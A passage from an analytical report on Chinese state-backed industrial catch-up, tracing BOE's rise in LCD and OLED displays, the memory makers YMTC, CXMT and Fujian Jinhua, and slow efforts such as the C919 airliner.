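In 2008 BOE won the backing of Hefei, an inland provincial capital that made household appliances. Marbridge Consulting's *BOE to Build 6G TFT-LCD Production Line in Hefei* (2008) describes an agreement that September to set up a company with 6 billion yuan of capital for a Gen 6 plant. The city cancelled plans for its first subway line to help pay for the plant, according to Pekingnology's *Local Govt as Venture Capital*. The plant opened in 2010, about six years after Japan's first Gen 6 plant. By 2011 Hefei owned 18% of BOE and had agreed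 to vote with its management on key decisions.

A later report by officials from another city, Luoyang, translated by Pekingnology, describes how the arrangement worked. Hefei and BOE set up a separate company for each plant. City funds take most of the shares and attract other investors, while BOE designs and runs the plant. Once the plant is running well, the city sells its shares, often to BOE, and invests the proceeds in another project. KrASIA's *Hefei grew its GDP 2,600% in 20 years* puts the city's total investment in BOE at 34 billion yuan. Cao's *How China's 'Hefei model' spawned a chipmaker's multibillion-dollar IPO plan* describes how Hefei later backed the memory maker CXMT in much the same way.

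BOE also received about $3.9 billion in subsidies between 2010 and 2021, by ITIF's count. In 2023 its subsidies of 3.8 billion yuan exceeded its profit of 2.5 billion. Counting equity, cash and discounts on loans, land and infrastructure, ITIF estimates that the state covers 50 to 70% of Chinese display makers' investment costs.

Cheap capital matters a lot here because depreciation, the yearly charge for the wear and ageing of a plant, makes up 30 to 40% of the cost of an LCD panel. In 京东方 (2025), BOE reported about 38 billion yuan of depreciation for 2024, seven times its net profit. A company whose investors demand a market return stops building when prices no longer cover depreciation. BOE could keep building as long as its sales covered materials, wages and interest, and a city was willing to finance the next plant.

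### Passing South Korea

BOE opened a Gen 8.5 line in Beijing in 2011, about five years after Sharp opened the first Gen 8 plant in Japan. In January 2017, BOE shipped more large LCD panels than LG Display for the first time, with 22.3% of the world total to LG's 21.6% (Kang, 2017, *China dethrones Korea in large displays*). TrendForce's *China to Surpass South Korea in Large-Size LCD Panels Market* (2017) put China ahead of South Korea in production capacity for large panels that year. That figure appears to include foreign-owned plants in China, so Chinese companies probably took the lead a little later. China passed South Korea in total display sales in 2021, with 41.5% of the market to South Korea's 33.2%, according to Omdia figures in Global Times.

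The Korean companies gave up most of the business soon afterwards. Samsung Display stopped making LCDs in June 2022. LG Display ended production of LCD television panels in South Korea at the end of that year, and in 2025 it completed the sale of its plant in Guangzhou to the Chinese company TCL. LG Display still makes LCDs for computers. South Korea's share of the LCD market fell from 36% in 2004 to 4% in 2024, while China's rose from nothing to 72%. Sharp closed its Gen 10 plant in Japan in 2024.

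Chinese panel makers have since limited their output more easily than solar firms have, probably because there are far fewer panel makers. In 2020, BOE took over two plants from CEC Panda, a state-owned rival, for about 13 billion yuan, according to BOE's *Annual Report 2020* (2021). Caixin's *Chinese Panel-Makers Report Solid Earnings in 2025 as Market Recovers* (2026) attributes the market's recovery to production cuts that steadied prices. Even BOE, the industry's winner, earned only 5.9 billion yuan on revenue of 204.6 billion in 2025, a profit margin of less than 3%.

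### One plant: the Gen 10.5 line in Hefei

BOE's Gen 10.5 plant in Hefei, the first of its size in the world, cost $6.95 billion (about 46 billion yuan). BOE broke ground on 2 December 2015 (Chu, 2015) and planned to start production in the second quarter of 2018. Production started early, on 20 December 2017, with a design capacity of 120,000 sheets of glass a month (BOE, 2017).

Chinese companies' share of LCD television panels of 60 inches or more rose from 3.6% to 33.9% in just over a year, according to IHS Markit's *Chinese Panel Makers Starting to Dominate Large LCD TV Panel Market* (2019). Most of that increase must have come from this plant, so the plant was probably near full output by early 2019, a little over three years after construction began.

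The company that owns the plant had 24 billion yuan of capital, of which BOE had put in 8.33%. City investment vehicles supplied the other 22 billion, but according to Pekingnology's translation, the project included 7.9 billion yuan of non-government money. Subtracting that leaves about 14 billion yuan of direct state equity, or roughly 30% of the plant's cost. The public share was higher with loans included, since they covered most of the remaining cost and state-owned banks do much of the lending in China.

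The return on this capital has been poor. In the first nine months of 2022, the plant's owner lost 2.7 billion yuan, about 11% of its capital, on revenue of 8.7 billion (Wang, 2022, *China's BOE to Spend Almost USD1 Billion to Hike Stake in Hefei*). That December, BOE agreed to pay 6.93 billion yuan for another 28.33% of the company. The seller was Hefei Xingrong, a city-backed investor (京东方, 2022). If Hefei Xingrong paid face value for the stake, it made about 2% in total over several years. The city also gained jobs and suppliers, which may have been worth more to it than a dividend.

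Panel makers had a bad year in 2022, and BOE's other plants have earned higher returns in good years. In 2020, when the pandemic had increased demand for screens, the Hefei company that apparently runs the old Gen 6 line earned 13.5% on its net assets, while companies in Chongqing and Fuzhou earned 8.7% and 3.7%. BOE's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the whole group's return on equity as 5.5% in 2022, 1.9% in 2023 and 4.1% in 2024. Without one-off gains, BOE would have lost money in 2022 and 2023.

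### OLED

Samsung began mass-producing OLED screens for phones in 2007. Chinese companies followed in small volumes around 2014, a lag of seven years, compared with three to six for the LCD generations. OLED screens are harder to make than LCDs because the factory has to deposit several layers of organic material, each a small fraction of a micron thick, on exactly the right pixels, and protect them from oxygen and moisture, which destroy them. The lag was shorter for flexible screens. BOE opened its first line for them in Chengdu in 2017, four years after Samsung's.

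The money for BOE's OLED effort came from the same sources. MacroPolo's *Samsung vs. BOE* put the cost at more than $10 billion, most of it borrowed from the state. Even so, Samsung still had over 90% of OLED phone screen sales when the paper was written, and OLED made up only about 1% of BOE's output by area in 2020.

China's share has since grown quickly, though the size of its lead depends on the measure. *我国OLED屏全球市占率达到52%* (吴, 2025) reports that China shipped 52% of the world's OLED screens by area in 2024, the first year it led its foreign rivals. For small and medium-sized screens, ITIF puts China's share at 50.5% in the first quarter of 2024, against South Korea's 48.2%. But ITIF's company figures for the same quarter give Samsung and LG a combined share of 58%.

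Quality is a clearer Korean advantage. Apple approved BOE as an iPhone supplier in 2021 but has used its screens mainly in cheaper models, and an analyst quoted by ITIF said Chinese panels were still behind in power use, weight and image quality. ITIF puts the overall lag at 18 months or less. The gap has nearly closed in the newest size of plant. On 17 June 2026 BOE began mass production in Chengdu on what Xinhua (2026) describes as one of the world's first Gen 8.6 OLED lines. The line cost 63 billion yuan and makes screens for laptops and tablets. BOE owns 53% of the Chengdu venture, far more than its original 8.33% stake in Hefei, and the local government covered about 30% of the cost.

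Cheap capital alone can't easily explain Chinese prices. ITIF cites a 6.7-inch OLED screen that costs $62 to make in South Korea, including $28 for materials, while Chinese suppliers have sold theirs for $20 to $23. Willy Shih of Harvard argues that only a company that can ignore its capital costs could charge so little. But the Chinese price is below even the Korean cost of materials, so Chinese companies must also have cheaper inputs, make a simpler screen or sell at a loss. Some are certainly losing money, and the city of Hefei does not always exit its investments as planned. It has agreed to take control of the unprofitable OLED maker Visionox by raising its stake from 11.5% to 31.9%, according to Yicai Global's *Visionox Soars by Limit*, while Visionox builds a 55-billion-yuan Gen 8.6 plant in the city.

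### What stayed foreign

Chinese factories have switched to domestic suppliers for far more of their materials than of their key machines. Nikon and Canon still supply most of the exposure tools. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which also makes lithography machines for chips, sells exposure tools for displays, but only for glass up to Gen 6.

OLED plants also need evaporation machines, which heat organic material in a vacuum so that its vapour settles on the glass through a fine metal mask. Canon Tokki of Japan dominated this market, and Samsung bought much of its early output, so Chinese companies had to wait for machines. BOE chose a Korean supplier, Sunic System, for its Gen 8.6 line. The organic material can also be printed with inkjets. 吴 reports that in November 2025 one Chinese toolmaker presented an inkjet machine for Gen 8.6 glass, and another presented equipment for bonding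 the finished layers. Each was the first Chinese machine of its kind, but they appeared only seven months before BOE's new line began mass production, too late to equip it.

Chinese companies have often acquired display-materials businesses from foreign suppliers. One bought LG Chem's business in LCD polarisers, the filters on either side of the glass, in 2021. 中国电子报's *天马点亮7英寸Micro LED车载标准品* (2025) reports that another took over part of Sumitomo Chemical's polariser business in July 2025. Chinese glassmakers now supply sheets for plants up to Gen 8.5, while the American company Corning built a factory beside BOE's Gen 10.5 plant. China remains more dependent on foreign companies for the organic compounds that emit light in OLED screens, especially on Universal Display of the United States, which owns important patents.

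### The dispute with Samsung

BOE got some of its OLED knowledge from Samsung without Samsung's permission. In 2023 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of executives and employees of Toptec, a Samsung supplier, for leaking display technology to BOE. A year later a Korean court sentenced a former Samsung engineer to six years in prison for passing OLED secrets to China.

Samsung Display also took BOE to the US International Trade Commission, which can ban imports made with stolen secrets. In July 2025 a judge there found that BOE had misappropriated at least one Samsung trade secret and used it in screens sold in the United States. The commission's *Issuance of Initial Determination on Violation of Section 337* (2025) adds that BOE failed to prove it had developed the technology itself or could have found it in public sources. The proposed ban would have lasted about 14 years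 and 8 months, according to Counterpoint Research's *SDC, BOE Reach Settlement Following ITC’s Preliminary Ruling* (2025). It would not have covered finished devices such as iPhones.

The commission never made a final ruling. In November 2025 the two companies asked it to end the case (Yicai Global, *BOE, Samsung Display End Long AMOLED IP Dispute, Withdraw All Claims*). The settlement is confidential, but OLED-Info's *Samsung Display and BOE ended their long OLED IP battle* reports that BOE will pay royalties. According to ip fray (2025), Samsung had lost a separate patent case in March after failing to show enough activity in the United States to qualify for protection there.

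The judge's finding of "at least one" secret does not show how much time BOE saved. Stolen process details can save a factory months of failed trials, and may partly explain why flexible screens took four years rather than seven. They matter less to the history of LCDs, because BOE paid for its first LCD process and gained its lead through larger plants.

### What money could buy

Between 2005 and 2017, BOE went from its first Gen 5 line to the world's most advanced LCD plant. This was possible because Nikon, Canon and other toolmakers sold to any paying customer, and Chinese cities kept funding BOE through every slump. The display record is strong evidence that, under those conditions, a state that keeps investing can take the lead in about twelve years, at a low return and with some help from leaked technology. Chinese memory makers had similar conditions until the export controls.

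The record offers much less guidance on how fast China could make the equipment itself. Analysts expect China to account for about 85% of the world's spending on display equipment between 2020 and 2027, so its toolmakers have had an enormous home market. They still have not displaced Nikon and Canon in display lithography, which is about a thousand times less exacting than the lithography advanced chips need. Surely part of the reason is that, as in solar, no embargo pushed buyers toward Chinese machines, so displays cannot show how much faster toolmakers would progress under one. The display record does suggest that lithography machines are among the last things a country catching up replaces, even with money, customers and two decades of practice.

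## The history of DRAM and NAND memory

Memory is the closest precedent for AI accelerators because it is also a chip industry, and foreign governments restricted its equipment while Chinese firms were still catching up. Three state-backed memory makers started in 2016. YMTC, in Wuhan, makes NAND and is now near the frontier. CXMT, in Hefei, makes DRAM and is two to three generations behind. Fujian Jinhua, in Jinjiang, also planned to make DRAM, but American sanctions stopped its plant just before full production.

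In DRAM, a computer's working memory, each cell stores one bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so it has to be refreshed many times a second. NAND flash keeps its data when the power is off, so phones and solid-state drives use it for storage. NAND makers add capacity mainly by stacking more layers of cells, whereas DRAM makers have to shrink each cell. Restrictions on fine lithography therefore hurt DRAM makers much more than NAND makers.

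| Milestone | DRAM (CXMT) | NAND (YMTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the state effort | 2016 | 2016 |
| First volume production | 2019 | 2019 |
| 10% of world output | about 9% of bits in 2026 | by 2025, in bits |
| Largest producer | not reached | not reached |
| Frontier parity | not reached | close since 2022 |
| Equipment independence | not reached | not reached |

A memory maker's market share depends heavily on whether it is measured in wafers, bits or revenue. In 2025 CXMT had 11 to 13% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity but produced only 9% of the bits, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). The paper's sales figures imply that CXMT had about 5% of the revenue. CXMT gets fewer bits from each wafer because its cells are larger and more of its dies fail.

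### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua had no DRAM technology, so it paid the Taiwanese contract chipmaker UMC to develop it. American prosecutors alleged that much of this technology came from Micron, the largest American memory maker. The US Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged* (2018) announced the indictment of Jinhua, UMC and three Taiwanese individuals. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Charges Chinese and Taiwanese Companies with Trade Secret Theft*, prosecutors claimed that former Micron employees had taken nearly 1,000 files, and that UMC used the secrets in them to develop its DRAM.

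A few days before prosecutors unsealed the indictment, the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List. Jinhua's $6 billion plant was then within months of full-scale production, according to Air Freight News. The company could no longer buy American equipment, and American and European suppliers and engineers left Jinjiang. Their departure probably did as much damage as the ban, because a new plant relies on its suppliers' engineers to install and tune the machines.

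UMC pleaded guilty and settled with Micron in 2021, according to TrendForce. Jinhua fought the charges, and in 2024 an American judge found it not guilty after a trial without a jury (GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*). Jinhua stayed on the Entity List despite the verdict. The sanctions ended its chance of becoming a serious competitor, but the company survived. In late 2024, it and CXMT were selling DDR4, a type of DRAM introduced ten years earlier, at half the usual price, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins producing DDR5 memory*.

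### YMTC and the bonded wafer

YMTC was founded in July 2016, and its first owners were the state-controlled chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, the Big Fund and investors from Hubei province. It took over a NAND project from XMC, a state-backed Wuhan chipmaker that had been working with the American firm Spansion. YMTC made a 32-layer chip in small numbers in 2018 and began mass-producing a 64-layer chip in 2019, two to three years after Samsung did.

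To build 3D NAND, a factory deposits a stack of alternating films, etches billions of narrow holes through the whole stack, and lines each hole with a material that traps charge. Each point where a hole crosses a conducting film becomes a memory cell. A taller stack holds more data in the same area, and its features can stay fairly coarse.

The chip also needs logic circuits to find the right cell, read it and send out the data. Manufacturers traditionally put these circuits beside or beneath the cells on the same wafer, where the heat of making the cells limits what kind of transistor the circuits can use. YMTC makes the cells on one wafer and the logic on another, then joins the two face to face through a dense grid of tiny copper contacts, a design it calls Xtacking. The logic can be faster, takes up no space beside the cells and is made at the same time as the cells. But YMTC has to process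 two wafers for every finished one and align them very precisely.

domain-b's *YMTC accelerates China's memory expansion push* (2026) credits Xtacking with letting YMTC raise density on DUV machines. The design did help, but YMTC's rivals don't use EUV for NAND either. The difficult machines in this industry etch holes and deposit films, so the EUV embargo cost YMTC very little. The bonding itself was good enough for others to want it. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia now bonds its wafers too, and Korean media reported in February 2025 that Samsung would license YMTC's patents for a future generation.

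In late 2022, YMTC's 232-layer chip was competitive with Micron's and Samsung's. But YMTC lost the help of American equipment engineers under the October 2022 rules, and Apple dropped a plan to buy its chips. Then in December the United States put the company on the Entity List. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC moves ahead with third fab in Wuhan despite US sanctions* reports that YMTC gets by with modified older machines and buys chemicals and parts through intermediaries, but calls it impossible for the company to keep its position without ASML's best equipment.

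That judgement was too pessimistic. TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs*, based on chips the firm had taken apart, describes a newer YMTC chip already on sale and approaching Samsung's and Micron's. China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026) reports that YMTC is mass-producing 267-layer chips and developing chips with more than 300 layers. SK hynix has a 321-layer chip, so YMTC is perhaps one generation behind SK hynix and about level with the other manufacturers.

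In the third quarter of 2026, YMTC shipped 16% of the world's NAND bits, up nearly four percentage points from a year earlier. It ranked third by bits shipped, behind Samsung and SK hynix, but fifth by revenue, with 13%. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) attributes the difference to YMTC's lower prices and to a product mix with few server drives, the most profitable part of the market.

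YMTC has also gone unusually far in replacing foreign equipment. Chinese suppliers provide more than half of the equipment in its third Wuhan plant, which was due to open in late 2026, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware in *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs*. The rest probably includes the hardest machines to replace, since Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching, deposition and cleaning and weakest in lithography and inspection. The third plant and the two additional ones will each process 100,000 wafers a month, compared with 200,000 for the two existing plants together.

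An earlier trial line used only Chinese tools, and some analysts thought it could help push YMTC past 15% of the NAND market by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions* called that optimistic. YMTC passed 15% of NAND bits on schedule, but its third plant was not yet due to open, so most of the growth presumably came from older plants with more foreign equipment.

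### CXMT's German inheritance

CXMT's founder, Zhu Yiming, ran a Chinese company that designed simpler memory chips and had no DRAM technology. He got it from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that had gone bankrupt in 2009. According to Wang and colleagues, a subsidiary of a Canadian patent firm bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications for some 30 million euros in 2015 and licensed a large set of them to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT's leaders have also claimed to hold 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

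The most valuable technology gained was a cell design called the buried wordline. Engineers measure the area of a DRAM cell in multiples of F², where F is roughly the width of the finest lines in the memory array. In Qimonda's design, the wire that switches each cell runs through a trench below the surface. This reduced the cell from 8F² to 6F², saving a quarter of the area without finer lithography. The three leading manufacturers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, now use the same basic design.

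CXMT also hired people who knew how to raise a factory's yield, which can't be learned from documents. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies, came to Hefei as a consultant. Ping Er-xuan joined after working at Micron, SanDisk and the American toolmaker Applied Materials. Some of the knowledge may have been obtained illegally. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT, and Korean courts similarly found that others had leaked display secrets to BOE.

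Hefei, the city that had financed BOE, put up 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for CXMT's first phase. City funds kept their shares through nearly a decade of losses. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025 but still had an accumulated deficit of 36.65 billion yuan. The ownership structure also resembles BOE's. CXMT owns just under a third of the companies behind two of its main plants but controls about three-quarters of the votes. It began volume production in 2019 with DDR4 chips on a 19 nm process, three to four years after Samsung began making a comparable generation.

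The United States has not put CXMT on the Entity List, although the Commerce Department considered doing so, according to a June 2026 news report on MEXC. CXMT has been on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies since January 2025, apart from a brief gap in 2026, and has sued to get off it. That list does not restrict private sales, according to The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list*, so it has done little direct damage so far.

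The equipment rules matter more to CXMT. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of American equipment to Chinese plants making DRAM at 18 nm or below. CXMT then started production on a process rated at 18.5 nm, just outside the limit (AleksandarK, *CXMT Starts 18.5 nm DRAM Production*). According to TrendForce, CXMT's newer DDR5 chips use a process of about 17 nm, compared with 12 nm at Samsung and SK hynix. In December 2024 the United States replaced the 18 nm test with limits on cell area and density, which are harder to avoid by renaming a process.

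### Why DRAM is hard to shrink without EUV

With the cell at 6F², manufacturers usually fit more memory on a wafer by reducing F. One exposure with immersion DUV can print lines about 40 nm wide, so a cell with features below 20 nm requires multipatterning. Long parallel lines are fairly easy to make this way, but capacitors are harder because they stand in a dense grid of holes, and the factory has to divide the pattern in two directions. As the holes narrow, the capacitors also have to become taller to hold enough charge for the chip to read. EUV can print many of the patterns that require multipatterning with DUV in a single exposure.

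All three leaders now use EUV in their newest DRAM, but Micron did not adopt it until 2025. CXMT's current process, G4, roughly matches the 1z generation, which Micron began producing in 2019. Micron made 1z and the next two generations, 1a and 1b, without EUV. Wang and colleagues accept that CXMT's next process, G5, could in theory follow Micron's route to 1a, though with growing difficulty.

CXMT reached 1z much later than Micron. A lack of EUV cannot explain that delay, and CXMT's late start, low yields and limited access to other foreign tools are better explanations. In Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Front-Runner CXMT Emerges as a DRAM Powerhouse* (2026), Kim Yang-paeng of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade calls the lack of EUV the biggest constraint on Chinese memory, and he may well be right about the generations after 1b.

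The size of CXMT's lag depends on the measure. TechInsights found the first G4 chips on sale around the start of 2025 and put CXMT three years behind the leaders. The industrial lag was about five years, measured from Micron's first volume production of 1z. CXMT is two generations behind 1b and three behind 1c, the leaders' newest.

The gap is smaller in the products customers buy. CXMT's LPDDR5X, a type of DRAM for phones, matches the rated speed of its rivals' chips, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). CXMT's densest DDR5 chip holds 24 gigabits, about one generation behind the leaders' 32 gigabits (Flanders-China's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production*). CXMT lags mostly on cost. Wang and colleagues estimate that a bit of DDR5 costs CXMT over 30% more to make than it costs the three leaders.

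CXMT is also working on ways around its lithography limits. Counterpoint Research (2026) describes its plans to bond wafers, as YMTC does, and to stand each cell's transistor upright, which could reduce the cell's area to 4F². At 17 nm, a 4F² cell would be as small as a 6F² cell at about 14 nm, without needing finer lines. Counterpoint's analysts think this could help CXMT overtake its rivals, which have more reason to protect their investment in existing equipment. But Samsung and SK hynix are developing similar cells and have more experience of bringing new designs to high yield, so CXMT would have to introduce its design early and manufacture it well.

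### High-bandwidth memory

CXMT has even more trouble with HBM. The dies are larger than those of ordinary DRAM, which lowers their yield, and any fault in stacking can ruin several good dies at once. For an eight-layer stack of HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's dies pass their tests and 70% of the stacks built from them work:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25

So about a quarter of the silicon ends up in a working product. If each layer carries the same risk, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work, and the share of silicon that ends up in a working product would fall to about 21%.

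Later reports fit that estimate. The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* said that by August 2026 CXMT was making small quantities of the next version, HBM3E, and that Alibaba and the chip designer Cambricon were testing it. In October, Popa (2026) reported in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that full production would begin within two months, even though only 20 to 30% of the chips worked, against about 70% at SK hynix. Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping accelerators with HBM from a supplier it had not named.

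SK hynix began volume production of HBM3E in March 2024. If CXMT keeps to its schedule, the industrial lag will be a little under three years, shorter than in ordinary DRAM, partly because CXMT may largely skip HBM3. Samsung and SK hynix already sell HBM4 and have sent customers samples of HBM4E, so HBM3E would put CXMT one generation behind the products on sale and two behind the samples. Financial News reported a gap of at least two generations in July, when CXMT was still working on HBM3.

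CXMT also had little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. Ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits per wafer and has lately earned higher margins. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025, and they expect government pressure to raise that number. Counterpoint lists HBM3 among the uses of the proceeds from CXMT's stock-market listing, but Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus.

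### Technology or shortage?

CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from under 1% in 2023 to 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 10% a year later, according to Counterpoint figures in *China's CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (Park, 2026). Its share slipped to 9% in the third quarter of 2026. The 2023 figure may be too low, because Wang and colleagues put CXMT's sales that year at $1.2 billion, which would have been about 2% of the market.

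Most of the increase since 2025 came from prices. Spending on AI data centres had caused a severe memory shortage, and the leaders had moved much of their capacity to HBM. Ordinary DRAM, which is almost all CXMT sells, became scarce and expensive. CXMT's average price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters, so it more than quadrupled in nine months. In the first quarter of 2026, the last of the three, the company shipped only 11% more bits.

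Rising prices increased CXMT's share of DRAM revenue because ordinary DRAM prices rose much faster than HBM prices. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from DDR memory was six times that of a year earlier, while HBM revenue had less than doubled, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). In 2025 CXMT made about 9% of the world's DRAM bits and earned 5% of the revenue. By mid-2026 Counterpoint still put it at roughly 9% of bits, but its share of revenue had risen to about 10%. Better technology and higher output therefore contributed very little to the increase.

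CXMT's earlier growth had more to do with technology and new plants. Its share of the world's DRAM bits had risen from zero to 9% in about six years, and TrendForce relays reports that its DDR5 yield rose from 50% to about 80%. Without modern products and the capacity to make them, the company couldn't have profited much from the shortage.

Higher prices also explain most of YMTC's revenue growth. Its parent company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was three times the quarterly average for 2025, based on figures in *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진* (황, 2026). The average price of its NAND was 2.7 times as high, which implies that volume grew by only about 9%. But YMTC's share of bits also rose over the year, so prices don't explain all of its gain against competitors.

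The shortage has also funded the next stage of catch-up. CXMT's gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs) was negative in 2024 and reached almost 90% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). In July 2026 the company listed in Shanghai and raised 57.9 billion yuan, or up to 66.6 billion by 황's account, about twice the amount planned in its prospectus. It plans to expand from 320,000 wafers a month to 420,000 in 2027.

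Forecasts of CXMT's share of the DRAM market differ widely. Counterpoint expects it to account for 11% of DRAM bits in 2028, while Nomura expects a market share of 18% by the end of that year. When prices fall, CXMT's higher costs will matter again, and it may again need Hefei to tolerate losses.

### Why the outcomes differ

The US put both Jinhua and YMTC on the Entity List, but at different stages. YMTC already had running factories, trained staff and a competitive chip. Jinhua had a nearly finished plant and a process that depended on a partner under indictment. An embargo seems to do the most harm just before volume production, when a company has spent most of its money and still needs its suppliers' help.

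Sanctions can't explain why YMTC is closer to the frontier than CXMT, since YMTC has faced tighter restrictions. Lithography explains more of the difference, and it will matter more as CXMT tries to go beyond the 1b node. The logic dies in AI accelerators also depend on fine lithography, and HBM is made of DRAM, so CXMT is the better guide to how fast China can make accelerators.

YMTC is more useful as evidence on equipment. It went from the Entity List to a plant with mostly Chinese equipment in about four years, whereas solar firms, which faced no embargo, took ten to twenty years to make a similar switch. The embargo only partly explains YMTC's speed, because Beijing's purchase rule also encouraged the switch and Chinese toolmakers were already selling etching and deposition machines in 2022. Still, this is the first case in China's record that shows buyers under an embargo speeding up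 the replacement of foreign machines. The replacement happened mainly in etching and deposition, where Chinese firms were least far behind.

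## Slow and failed efforts, and catch-up by other states

Solar panels, displays, batteries and memory are the usual examples of Chinese industrial policy because those industries succeeded, which creates a selection problem. All four had state money, patient local governments and a large home market, but the failures may have had them too, in which case these advantages explain little. To judge the odds of a new effort, one needs to know what share of all comparable efforts succeeded. Failures are harder to find because a chip factory that never opened drops out of the news much sooner than a solar company that bankrupts its foreign rivals.

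Some of the slow efforts below may be unfinished rather than failed. BOE and CXMT both had long periods of losses, and a list of failures written at the time might have included them.

### Scorecards of Made in China 2025

Judging China by its Made in China 2025 plan avoids the selection problem, because officials chose the targets before anyone knew the results. A government advisory body published more than 250 targets across ten sectors in 2015. Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, a staff paper for a US congressional commission, judge that China broadly met its targets in about half of the sectors. The successes were electric vehicles, electrical equipment, ships, space equipment, and medicines and medical devices. "Half" is a little generous, because the plan put space and aviation in one sector, and China missed all seven aviation targets. Of the 40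 targets the paper examines individually, China met 14 and missed 19. Five had mixed results and two were too vague to judge.

Other counts are much more favourable. The South China Morning Post's *Made in China 2025* found in 2024 that China had achieved 86% of more than 260 goals. *Made in China 2025* from CKGSB, a Beijing business school, quotes an estimate of 60 to 70%. The counts probably differ because they measure different kinds of goal. Blaugher and colleagues look mostly at market share and local sourcing, and a company can often make a product years before it wins many customers. Scorecards that require world leadership are stricter. The European Chamber of Commerce in China found clear leadership in only three of the ten sectors, which NBC Connecticut lists as shipbuilding, high-speed rail and electric cars. Bloomberg found it in five of 13 technologies.

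How often China met its targets also depends on how ambitious they were. China already built 36% of the world's ships by tonnage in 2015, so its shipbuilding targets mostly followed the existing trend. Its train makers earned 16% of their sales abroad, short of the 40% target, largely because they were busy equipping about 16,000 miles of new high-speed line at home.

The targets China missed include many for precise machinery and parts. Chinese firms had about a third of the domestic market for computer-controlled machine tools, against a target of 80%. Foreign firms held 90% of the market for high-end ball screws, the threaded shafts that position a tool, and were the only suppliers of many X-ray tubes and detectors. Chinese suppliers of chipmaking equipment were meant to have half of the domestic market by 2020, but had 16% in late 2024. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois,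 Black and Rosen, 2025), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, also lists high-end machine tools, commercial aircraft and cutting-edge chips among China's remaining dependencies. Lithography machines belong with these products.

### The C919 and its engines

Five Chinese efforts show different ways of being slow or failing.

| Effort | Start | Money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
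| C919 airliner | 2008 | $49 to 72 billion in state-related finance by 2020 | 43 delivered by September |
| CJ-1000A jet engine | 2011 | no separate figure | certification expected in 2027 or 2028 |
| HSMC chip factory | 2017 | about 15 billion yuan of a planned 128 billion | closed in 2021 |
| Tsinghua Unigroup | 2013, in chips | about 200 billion yuan of debt | under new owners since 2022 |
| Combustion-engine cars | 1984 | no reliable total | Chinese brands lead the market, mainly through electric cars |

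The C919, a single-aisle jet made by the state company COMAC, competes with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. COMAC planned a first flight in 2014 and a first delivery in 2016, according to ITIF's *COMAC* (2026). The plane first flew in 2017, and COMAC delivered the first one to an airline in December 2022, six years late.

CSIS's *China's COMAC* identified $49 billion in funding for COMAC up to 2016, and reached a total of $72 billion by assuming that loans and bonds continued at the same pace until 2020. Almost all of the funding was loans and bonds, and reported direct subsidies were less than 0.2%, so ITIF overstates what is known when it puts COMAC's subsidies at $72 billion. The Jamestown Foundation notes that COMAC has lost only about $3 billion since its founding, and infers that the company used far less money than it could have. That inference is only partly convincing, because a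 company can record development spending as an asset instead of a loss. State shareholders were still funding COMAC in November 2025, when they put in another 44 billion yuan, as Dou (2025) reported in *China's C919 Jet Maker Get USD6.2 Billion Capital Injection*.

COMAC was late with the C919 even though it bought most of the difficult parts abroad. Only 14 of the aircraft's 82 main suppliers are Chinese, and half of those are joint ventures with foreign firms. COMAC still had to make the parts work together and prove to regulators that the whole aircraft was safe. Certification also slows the switch to Chinese suppliers, because regulators approve a particular design, and COMAC has to seek approval again if it changes an important supplier.

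Production has been slow too. COMAC delivered 15 C919s in 2025, after reportedly cutting its target from 75 to 25 (Chen, *C919 Deliveries Fall Short Despite Reported Cuts To Production Target*). That summer the United States halted exports of the plane's engines for several weeks (Reuters, *China's COMAC falls behind on C919 aircraft delivery targets, filings show*). CAPA reports that COMAC's deliveries fell by 35% this year and blames poor access to Western engines and avionics (*What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*).

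The C919 seems to work well. Each one makes 3.2 flights a day on average, compared with 3.7 for an A320, according to Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026). *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) cites sources who said European test pilots had found no major hardware risks by July, though the date of European certification was still unclear. The aviation analyst Aboulafia (2025) counts COMAC as a success because it entered an industry that hardly anyone enters. That is a fair judgement of the airliner, but COMAC can't build it without foreign suppliers.

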